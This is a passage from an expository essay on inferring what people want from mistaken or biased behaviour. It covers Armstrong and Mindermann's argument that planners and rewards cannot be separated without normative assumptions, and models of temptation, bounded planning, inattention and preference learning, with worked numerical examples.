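| Anti-greedy planner, reward of −1 for whatever he does | To avoid everything he does | He always takes the worst option | Anything except what he does |
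| True planner and true reward, both reversed | To file as late as possible | His planning works against him | Make him later still |

Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite. The two negations in the reversed pair therefore cancel, and −p with the reward −R behaves the same way as p with the reward R. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the reversal sounds almost natural. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

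### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward generates that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the behaviour plus a few short instructions, such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 for this action and 0 for any other." All three are therefore close in complexity to the simplest pair that fits, and a preference for short programs gives no strong reason to reject them.

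The same reasoning applies to the reversed pair, which differs from the original only by two changes of sign. A program that finds the highest number in a list is no longer than one that finds the lowest.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both of these steps for any programming language in which the few operations their proofs use have short programs. Whether a given language qualifies is a matter of judgement, and they note that someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest program, so they call the general versions of these claims "semi-formal." They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it could still allow a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

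Armstrong and Mindermann have not proved the last step of their argument. They can conclude that simplicity favours the wrong answer only if the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. One argument is that the sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to reproduce such differences. Another argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract people's goals from their behaviour without finding one.

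These arguments about simplicity are weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is itself enormously complex, since it includes every response to every situation. If people act as they do because they want things and plan imperfectly to get them, the shortest description of their behaviour may be one that mentions those wants and plans. The arguments also seem to prove too much. A physicist could describe the history of the universe with a "law" that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. However, this reply does not rule out the reversed pair, because a true description of someone's wants and planning is about as long as one that reverses both. Adopting the reversed description is the worst mistake an assistant could make, because it would then pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

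### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that nobody can learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, because every observation is consistent with both accepting and rejecting them.

They illustrate the need with a hand of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and Bob has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls, which means she stays in and the players compare hands. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want Bob to like her, hope he wins, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Calling is sensible in both cases, but her goals are opposite.

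Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would normally settle the matter, but the observer must assume that she doesn't then start playing to lose. Examining her internal reasoning might also help. If Alice were a computer program, one version might calculate the odds from a variable called "cards" and another from one called "Bob's behaviour." The observer would still have to be sure that each variable represented what its name suggested.

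Sometimes even an agent's complete and readable program is not enough to determine its preferences. In the post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. With the same program, the switch could have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it from a constraint, or changed what it enjoys.

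A reader of that post objected that a few obvious requirements would be enough. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, and argued that we can reject any theory on which they wanted to be stabbed instead, along with any planner that is bad at getting what its owner wants. Armstrong agreed that such requirements exclude the degenerate and reversed pairs, but did not agree that they lead to a safe answer. Many less absurd pairs would remain, and he thinks that excluding them one by one amounts to writing in the right answer by hand.

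This exchange seems to me the right place to locate the disagreement.

 Both sides accept that an observer must add something to the behaviour, and they differ over how much.

### People agree about each other's mistakes

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often match. Alanqary and colleagues showed 18 people an agent trying to reach one of three gems behind locked doors. In one animation, the agent wasted a key and could no longer reach the gem it wanted. Viewers recognised the goal as soon as the agent opened the wrong door. A softmax model's estimate shifted towards a different gem, the only one the agent could still reach. Across 16 animations, the inferences of a model that allowed for mistaken plans and slips correlated at 0.87 with the viewers' average judgements.

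Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree, and take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. If so, a designer could try to copy those assumptions into a machine. But the agreement has limits. Alanqary and colleagues gave viewers a short list of possible goals and designed the mistakes themselves, and people differ on harder questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which participants disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

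In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Rohin Shah suggests that people may be born with a tendency to assume that others are fairly good at getting what they want. Shah also considers combining what people say with what they do. An observer could ask the late filer whether he wants a reminder, but his answer is also behaviour. To use it, the observer has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants.

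A system that considers several possible reward functions still needs assumptions. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on the average of the reward functions that remain. If it assigns equal probability to a reward function and its negative, the average is zero and gives no guidance.

If a person always plans perfectly, watching them in enough different environments can resolve most of the ambiguity left by a single environment. But if the planner is unknown, the reversed pair, in which the utilities are negated and the planner acts against them, fits the behaviour in every environment. Extra environments help only if the observer can assume something about how the planner carries over between them, or already knows what the person wants in some of them.

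### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's biases using such assumptions, instead of relying on a hand-built model of each bias. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version they also assumed that the observer knows the reward in some tasks, and in another that the person is close to optimal.

The demonstrators were simulated agents moving through 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or biased towards immediate rewards, and each type also had a version that chose with softmax noise. A neural network designed to imitate planning stood in for the unknown planner.

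In the version with known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 tasks how an agent planned, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the version without known rewards, the researchers trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum true reward this achieved.

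| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases therefore beat assuming the wrong ones, at least when the same kind of network did the planning. But the network planned imperfectly. For the optimal agent, exact planning achieved 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Exact planning also did well on most of the biased agents without noise, although it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that planning approximately lost more than learning the biases gained. That conclusion fits the agents without noise better than the noisy ones. Exact planning achieved only 8.7% on the agent with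 plain softmax noise and averaged 71.9% over all twelve agents, well below either learned planner.

The figure of 2.6% is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The method did not assume that the agent was trying to do well, so it could not tell a reward from its opposite. Yet it was the best of these methods at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

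All of this took place in simulation, where results could be checked against the true rewards. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption both versions depend on. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from behaviour whose rewards are known, so it needs cases where someone can say confidently what a person wanted.

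### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* explains why predictive accuracy is a poor guide to a person's preferences. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The observer can predict perfectly by looking up the answer in the table, but the problem remains unsolved.

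The four explanations for the late filer's behaviour predict the same actions but imply different things about what an assistant should correct. This is why Christiano treats the error model as central to the problem.

He is also unsure that the problem has an answer. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped, and the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be something like reproductive success, which is not what people asking the question want to know. He thinks progress in cognitive science could produce a better answer, but will more likely show that the question was not well defined.

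## Modelling mistaken plans and systematic biases

Observers can't tell from behaviour alone what people want and how they go wrong, so they have to assume something about people's mistakes. In a softmax model, errors are random, but many real mistakes follow a pattern. People give in to nearby temptations, make plans that lead to dead ends, overlook things in front of them, and try options before they know what they like. Researchers can build any of these mistakes into the agent model and apply Bayes' rule as before. An observer with such a model infers the mistakes and the utilities together, and can conclude that a person has a goal they rarely reach.

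### Temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who make plans and later abandon them. They used hyperbolic discounting, a formula from psychology for how much a delayed reward matters to someone now:

value now = utility ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The constant k sets how steeply value falls with delay. At k = 0, delay makes no difference. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, their values are 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers the $110. After 30 days, the person switches to the $100. A person whose valuations fell by the same percentage with each day of delay would never switch.

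The formula doesn't specify whether the person foresees the switch. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive agent, which expects to keep valuing things as it does today, from a sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts its own future choices. Both plan by simulating the choices they will face later. The naive agent discounts the rewards in those simulated choices by their delay from today, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero at each choice and so evaluates it as it will when the time comes.

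In the main example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut store on the way. A simple preference for donuts doesn't explain this well, because another branch of the same store was closer to where she started. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut store.

Suppose, for illustration, that k = 1, donuts are worth 5 and the café is worth 12. The nearer donut store is 3 steps from the start, the one on the way to the café is 4 steps away, and the café is 6. At the start, Alice values the café at 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7 and the nearest donuts at 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, so she sets off for the café. Outside the second donut store, she values donuts at 5, because she can have them at once, and the café, two steps further on, at 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so she buys donuts. Beth knows that she would do the same, so she compares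 the nearest donuts, at 1.25, with an 8-step detour to the café, at 12 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.33, and takes the detour.

An observer who knows everything except the café's value can infer a range for it from each route. If the café were worth less than 8.75 to Alice, she would have gone to the nearer donut store, and if it were worth more than 15, she would have walked past the second one. Beth's detour puts the value between 11.25 and 15. Alice's route is still evidence that she likes the café more, even though she ate donuts.

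Evans and colleagues' model is given much less information than this observer. It has to infer the utilities, k, the amount of softmax noise, the agent's beliefs about which places are open, and whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or does not discount. In one test, an agent ate donuts in two episodes out of three and took Beth's detour to the café in the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the agent preferred the café. A model without discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and attributed the detour to noise. The 0.59 depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

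### How human judges explained the same routes

Evans and colleagues then tested how people explain these episodes. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the agent go to the café twice and knew that it had accurate information. They gave their highest ratings to the explanation that Alice gave in to temptation, and they favoured the explanation that Beth was avoiding it. They found it less plausible that the agent wanted variety or a long walk.

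Participants in the second experiment had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. Many supposed that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut store or liked the second one better. Some thought that Beth was heading for a noodle shop and found it closed when she arrived. The three leading explanations for each route were the same for the participants and the model, and temptation ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences for both. Temptation fits these routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as they did in the numbers above, so under Bayes' rule it gets a lower probability than an explanation that works for many utilities.

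In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes in which the agent mostly ate donuts, and 54% of them, plus or minus 7 points, judged that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59, but the range includes an even split. The 54% is also a share of people, whereas the 0.59 is a probability. If every participant had thought the agent 59% likely to prefer the café and named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the café. The result is better evidence against a rule that just counts choices, because nearly everyone who followed that rule would have answered "donuts."

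### Plans that stop short

Alice's plan fails because her valuations change. A plan can also fail because the person didn't think it through, and the softmax rule handles this case badly. A softmax agent works out the exact value of every possible action and then makes random errors when choosing, but people rarely calculate so far ahead.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches a few steps ahead, acts on what it has found and then searches again. Each search has a randomly drawn limit on the number of situations the agent can examine. The agent prefers to examine situations with a low score, which is the distance travelled to reach the situation plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. The probability of examining a situation is proportional to exp(−score ÷ γ). This is the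 softmax rule again, now applied to the search instead of the choice of action. When the agent reaches the limit, it follows the path to the last situation it examined. It searches again only when it reaches the end of that path or finds itself somewhere unexpected.

Such an agent can get stuck. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place it in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. If the agent ignores doors when it estimates the remaining distance, it may use its only key on the first door to a gem and then find a second locked door behind it.

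To infer the goal, an observer could in principle add up the probabilities of every plan the agent might have made. There are far too many, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed an approximation called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses from the prior, each pairing a possible goal with a plan that is still empty, and give them equal weight.
2. When the agent moves, check whether each hypothetical plan already covers the present step. If it doesn't, run the short search above to extend it.
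3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new observation if that hypothesis were true.
4. If a few hypotheses come to hold most of the weight, discard the weak ones and copy the strong ones. Then try variations, such as a goal close to where the agent is now, or a new plan from the point where the old one parted from the agent's path. Bayes' rule determines how often to accept a variation.
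5. At any moment, add up the weights of the hypotheses that share a goal. The total is the estimated probability of that goal.

The observer plans only as far ahead as the hypothetical agents do, which greatly reduces computation. In the maze with gems, the method took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for a standard softmax method designed to work out complete plans in advance.

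The two kinds of model also lead to different inferences about an agent that turns back. A softmax rule applied to single steps treats undoing a step as an ordinary random error, so an agent that walks away from one gem may still want it. Under the search model, turning back to fetch a key means that the agent has made a new plan, and if only one gem requires that key, the key reveals the goal. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths, six of which were wasteful or unsuccessful. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with a softmax method.

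### Separate mistakes in goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues extended this agent by adding two more kinds of error between utilities and actions. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, and it may take a random action instead of the one it planned. When the agent in their maze wasted a key and locked itself out of the gem it wanted, the softmax model inferred that it must want the one gem still within reach. The model assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every action, and an agent that knew the key was its last chance would hardly ever waste it. The softmax model could fit the viewers' judgements only at the noisiest setting that the researchers tried.

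In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and sometimes misspelled it. The viewers knew the five possible words in advance. When the agent stacked "paer," the 27 viewers in the analysis recognised "pear" at once. The softmax model rated "reap" more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer." Across 16 animations, the full model's correlation with viewers' average judgements was 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 with the gems.

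The full model didn't always perform best. In the maze, models that allowed only for mistaken actions did slightly better on paths where the agent had taken only a few wrong steps. With the blocks, other models slightly outperformed the full model on both mistaken plans and mistaken actions. The softmax model correlated highly with viewers' judgments even on the short-sighted plans, probably because the agent could undo those mistakes in one or two moves, which made them look much like mistaken actions. Modelling planning errors separately therefore matters most when the mistake is long or irreversible. Leaving out mistaken actions hurt performance more with the blocks, where the model without them was the worst of all.

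Viewers were much better at naming the goal than at explaining what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether a mistake had occurred, viewers noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. An observer can evidently recognise a goal without diagnosing the error, but an assistant often needs to do both, since reminding someone to plan ahead doesn't help if their mistake was dropping a block.

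### Things people overlook

A driver may cross a patch of ice without noticing it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models such a driver as someone who plans well using a simplified picture of the road. The driver chooses which objects to include in the picture, and each one takes a unit of effort. The driver is most likely to choose a picture that leads to a good trip and contains few objects, but habit also affects the choice. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may be inclined to ignore ice, and the model represents this as a penalty for noticing it.

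A driver with a penalty of 10 is more likely than not to notice a patch only if noticing it improves the trip by more than 11 units. In one simulated scene, this driver crosses a harmless patch but avoids one where a skid could end in a collision with a parked car, which lowers the trip's utility by 100 units. A driver with a penalty of 100 crosses both patches.

The researchers then gave standard inverse reinforcement learning 100 trips by a driver with the milder bias, in a scene with two patches of ice between traffic cones, and supplied the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. Because the standard method assumes that drivers see everything, it could explain the crossings only by adding a bonus for visiting ice or by assuming more noise. An automated car that adopted such a bonus would steer towards ice. The method still fitted the trips poorly. The simulated driver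 crossed the two patches about equally often, but the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second, and it sometimes failed to reach its destination.

When the model allows for inattention, it recovers some biases better than others. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated their habits from 125 trips each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly all drivers notice one whatever their habits, so their driving provides little evidence of those habits. In a more realistic simulator, with scenes recorded from real traffic, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate a driver's biases.

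All of these drivers were simulated, and each driver's beliefs about the road stayed fixed for a whole trip. The method also assumed that the rewards were known. It can distinguish a driver who overlooks ice from one who sees it only if we already know that the driver doesn't want to skid.

### Foresight that varies

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their model combines several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, which were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the pedestrians. The weight on each planner varies with the situation, so the model can represent a person who looks further ahead at the kerb than in the middle of the road.

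The model predicted people's next action better than standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited foresight. On held-out episodes, its accuracy was 64.7% for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method. A version with one fixed planning distance reached 61.0% and 65.4%. Limited foresight alone therefore accounts for much of the improvement for pedestrians, while most of the improvement for drivers came from combining different planning distances.

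The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The new model's rewards correlated with the standard model's at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from two training runs of the new model correlated only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Better prediction is also weak evidence of a better reward. A plain imitation program, which infers no reward, predicted 68.9% and 79.4% of actions. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, a learner that predicted well inferred rewards that were almost worthless.

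Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire responses, as a check from outside the task. More anxious pedestrians varied their foresight less (correlation −0.30), but this link was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for task scores. More impulsive drivers shifted further towards longer planning near another vehicle. Among pedestrians, impulsivity was instead linked to a shift towards shorter planning, but not significantly. These results hint that the model captures something about the person, but they don't test whether it infers the person's goals correctly.

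### People who are still finding out what they like

The examples so far assume that the person knows what they want, even if they fail to get it. But someone new to a film service may watch comedies, documentaries and thrillers before discovering that they like thrillers best. An observer who treats these early experiments as expressions of taste will overestimate how broad the viewer's interests are.

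In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can prove about a person who is still learning their own preferences. They first assumed only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find the person's favourite option simply by predicting that it is their most recent choice. Over time, the observer loses at most slightly more from wrong predictions than the person loses by experimenting.

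The observer is not guaranteed to learn more than the person's favourite option. The proof uses the example of a viewer who picks thrillers every time. The viewer's choices would be the same whether they enjoyed all genres equally or only thrillers. A recommender that has inferred only the favourite has no basis for choosing another genre when it runs out of thrillers.

If the person instead settles into softmax choice as their estimates of the options improve, the observer can recover the whole reward function. The observer takes the logarithm of how often the person has chosen each option, subtracts the average of these logarithms and divides by β. Suppose β = 1 and a viewer has chosen thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. The inferred gap between thrillers and comedies is 1.25, and the gap between comedies and documentaries is 0.69. The viewer's early experiments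 distort these numbers, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error tends to zero as long as the person learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option now and then.

This guarantee requires the observer to know β. It also depends on the softmax assumption that a person who chooses comedies more often than documentaries enjoys them more. If the service puts comedies at the top of the screen, what looks like the viewer's second preference may only be a habit of clicking on what comes first.

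### What the right error model buys

People who sometimes choose second-best options reveal how those options compare, which they would not do if they always chose the best one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many systematic biases can also make preferences easier to infer. They simulated agents with different biases in small decision problems and measured how much an observer could learn about their rewards. When the observer knew the bias exactly, every kind of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses could make an agent's rewards easier to infer than those of a perfectly rational agent.

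One of their examples has a hole in the ice, a large reward on the far side and a small reward near the agent. A rational agent goes around the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth anything, so its path shows whether it values that reward.

The same thing happened in a simulation of a car merging into traffic, where the observer had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook recklessly if they valued speed enough, and otherwise merged. From this behavior, the observer learned about as much as from the answer to one yes-or-no question.

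These gains disappear if the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased agent as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, if a short-sighted agent takes a nearby reward, an observer who assumes softmax noise concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, even though the agent never considered it.

In many of the simulations, an observer with only an approximate model of the agent's bias did better than one who assumed softmax noise. This was true when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, and when it assumed one form of short-sightedness but the agent had another. The result is encouraging for designers, who will never know a person's biases exactly, but in each case the observer was at least right about the general kind of bias.

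### Agreement with observers is not accuracy

Most of the evidence for these models is their correlation with human judgements, and researchers still test new models this way. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between its model's inferences and those of 60 people who watched an agent build with blocks and inferred its goals and actions. If people share a mistaken idea about each other, a model that copies their judgements will reproduce the mistake, and its correlation will be higher as a result.

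Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on paths where they knew the goal, so agreement can be compared with accuracy. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path. Both softmax methods had to sample situations to plan for, because most of the tasks contain too many to cover. One sampled at random, while the other focused on situations from the paths it was about to be given, an advantage no real observer would have.

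| Task | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Softmax, random sampling | Softmax, told the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi delivering a passenger (3 goals) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Maze with keys and gems (3 goals) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The softmax method with advance knowledge found the true goal more often than Sequential Inverse Plan Search in all four tasks. In the maze, however, this type of method had matched human judgement less closely, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.89 for Sequential Inverse Plan Search. This comparison is rough, because the correlations come from a pilot study with only eight people and ten paths. Sequential Inverse Plan Search also assigned more confidence to the true goal in every task except the taxi.

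Where researchers know the goal, they can measure accuracy directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this in a small study of five people, who each produced 30 paths per task. By the same point along the path, their method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. These figures are better evidence than a correlation with onlookers' judgments, because they come from real human planning. But reaching a gem in a puzzle is a much simpler goal than eating a healthy diet, which people may have mixed feelings about.

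Researchers have no ground truth for what people value in their own lives. Chan and colleagues point out that checking a model against people's own statements doesn't solve this, because a researcher who is wrong about the biases in those statements will only see the error confirmed. They therefore used simulated agents whose rewards they had set themselves. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge the problem and call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard for these methods.

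### The smoker who may not want to quit

Evans and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A softmax model would predict this behaviour well but infer that the person wants to smoke. A model with hyperbolic discounting can attribute the smoking to temptation instead. But other people smoke every day because they enjoy it and accept the risk, and the same model could misclassify their preference as a mistake.

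Suppose that a cigarette gives both kinds of smoker 4 units of pleasure immediately. The regretful smoker expects 6 units of harm one step later and discounts it with k = 1, which halves it to 3. The contented smoker expects 3 units of harm and doesn't discount it. At the moment of choice, both value smoking 1 unit more than abstaining, so the softmax rule predicts the same behaviour from them. Without the discounting, smoking leaves the regretful smoker 2 units worse off and the contented smoker 1 unit better off. An assistant that hid the cigarettes would therefore help the regretful smoker but annoy the contented one.

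The observer's conclusion then depends on the discounting it assumed. Suppose the observer knows that the pleasure is worth 4 and thinks the later harm is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 16. It sees someone smoke at every opportunity and, for simplicity, assumes no random noise.

| Assumed k | Levels of harm at which the person would smoke | Probability that smoking is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
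| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 to 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 to 16 | 75% |

The smoker's behaviour is the same in every row. The more strongly the observer assumes that people discount the future, the more certain the observer becomes that they don't want what they choose. Adding false beliefs, inattention or short-sighted planning to the model would give the observer other ways to reach the same conclusion. The person might not know the risk, think about it when lighting up, or look far enough ahead.

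Bayes' rule offers some protection against this because it favours explanations that fit without fine-tuning. This is why temptation did poorly as an explanation of Alice's and Beth's unusual routes. But the protection is weak for the smoker, because a wide range of utilities combined with strong discounting predicts daily smoking, and behaviour this simple and regular does little to rule out false explanations.

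Leaving the bias out, as in the first row of the table, also means making an assumption, namely that nobody who smokes every day could wish to stop. Many smokers would disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should not take people's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it. They also warn that even helpful uses of goal inference could reduce people's autonomy, and ask designers to make sure that the people they help have willingly agreed to it.

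Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as the person's real preferences, so in their model a wish that grows stronger as the cigarette gets closer is a temptation by definition. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since the model can't establish which of a person's conflicting wishes should count. The assumption suits a smoker who regrets every cigarette, but it works less well for others, such as someone who resolves every Sunday to skip Friday's party, goes anyway and is always glad they did.

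Choices made in advance can at least distinguish the two smokers. Two steps before the next cigarette, its pleasure is worth 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 to the regretful smoker and its harm 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so this smoker would rather not have it. The contented smoker would still want it. If the regretful smoker is sophisticated, like Beth, they may throw the packet away the night before. A naive one will see no need to, because they expect to refuse the cigarette in the morning.

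## Gathering observations that tell choices from slips

A smoker who throws the packet away the night before gives an observer evidence that months of watching the smoker light up would not. Observers can often arrange to see more evidence of this kind. Choice errors depend on how the options compare, while slips depend on how hard the action is to carry out. An observer can therefore learn which kind of error is occurring by changing one of these factors and holding the other fixed.

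### Six kinds of evidence

Suppose a woman uses her phone to book a seat on the same train every week. She usually gets a window seat, but on 12% of trips she ends up on the aisle. She may be wavering, her thumb may be slipping, or she may want the aisle on some days, in which case she has made no error.

The table shows how often she would end up on the aisle under each explanation. It assumes that wavering follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and a utility gap of 2, that doubling the length of the trip doubles the gap, and that drawing the seats smaller doubles how often she slips. It also assumes she notices every slip and corrects it if the app lets her.

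| What changes | She wavers | Her thumb slips | She sometimes wants the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she books the same trip again | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| The trip is twice as long | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| The seats on the screen are smaller | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| She can swap seats for free | 12% | 0% | 12% |

Repeating the choice shows how much her behaviour varies, which a single booking can't, but it doesn't show why. It can also mislead, because she will seem more certain than she is if she rebooks last week's seat out of habit, and too careless if she just likes an occasional change.

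As at the drinks machine, higher stakes make choice errors rarer, but slips persist unless she also takes more care. The longer trip may also change what she wants, since an aisle seat makes it easier to stretch her legs.

Making the action harder should produce more slips without affecting choice errors, as long as it becomes equally hard for every option. If only the window seats are hard to hit, someone choosing a seat may decide they aren't worth the trouble and book an aisle seat on purpose. An observer would be wrong to count those bookings as slips.

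When people can undo an action, how quickly they do so helps distinguish a slip from a choice. If someone choosing a seat on her phone swaps it within a second, her thumb probably slipped. If she swaps it an hour later, she may have reconsidered or learned something new, such as who is sitting next to her. Leaving the seat unchanged is weaker evidence of what she intended, because she may not have noticed a slip or may not care enough to fix it.

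In the drift-diffusion model, close choices tend to take longer, so a long pause before the traveler books an aisle seat suggests she was wavering. If she books the aisle at her usual speed and then quickly taps the window seat, the aisle booking was more likely a slip. But she may also be slow because she is cautious or because someone is talking to her. Comparing her response time with her own times on trips where the choice is easy helps account for this.

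The observer can separate the errors directly by asking her "Did you mean to press that?" to check for a slip and "Are you glad you chose it?" to check for a choice error. But she may not remember, or she may defend a choice she regrets. Asking before the train leaves can also make her reconsider, so that her answer no longer describes what she wanted when she pressed the button.

If none of the first four tests changes how often she sits on the aisle, she may want to sit there sometimes, or a planning error could be producing the same record. Perhaps one train in eight has its carriages the other way round, and she misreads the seat map on those trips. She would then press the seat she meant to press, however large the buttons were, and have no reason to swap it until she boarded. Asking which seat she thinks she has booked would reveal the mistake.

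### A list of choices can manufacture a taste

Economists often measure people's attitudes to risk with a list of choices between a safer and a riskier option. The riskier option improves from row to row, so an attentive person starts with the safer one and switches at some point. The number of safe choices serves as a measure of caution.

Suppose the list has ten rows and someone truly wants the safe option in three of them, but picks at random on 30% of rows. In each of those three rows, this person takes the safe option 85% of the time, and in each of the other seven, 15% of the time. The average number of safe choices is 3 × 0.85 + 7 × 0.15 = 3.6, so the person looks more cautious than they are. Someone who truly wants the safe option in seven rows, and is equally careless, takes it 6.4 times on average and looks bolder. In general,

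average number of safe choices = n + e × (5 − n)

where n is the number of rows in which the person wants the safe option and e is the share of rows on which they pick at random. Random picks favour neither option, but they pull everyone's count towards five. Whether careless people look timid or bold therefore depends on which rows the designer put in the list.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues used this effect in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* to test a finding, reported in several experiments, that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. They suspected that these people only made more errors, on lists where errors look like caution. If so, a list where errors look like risk-taking should reverse the finding.

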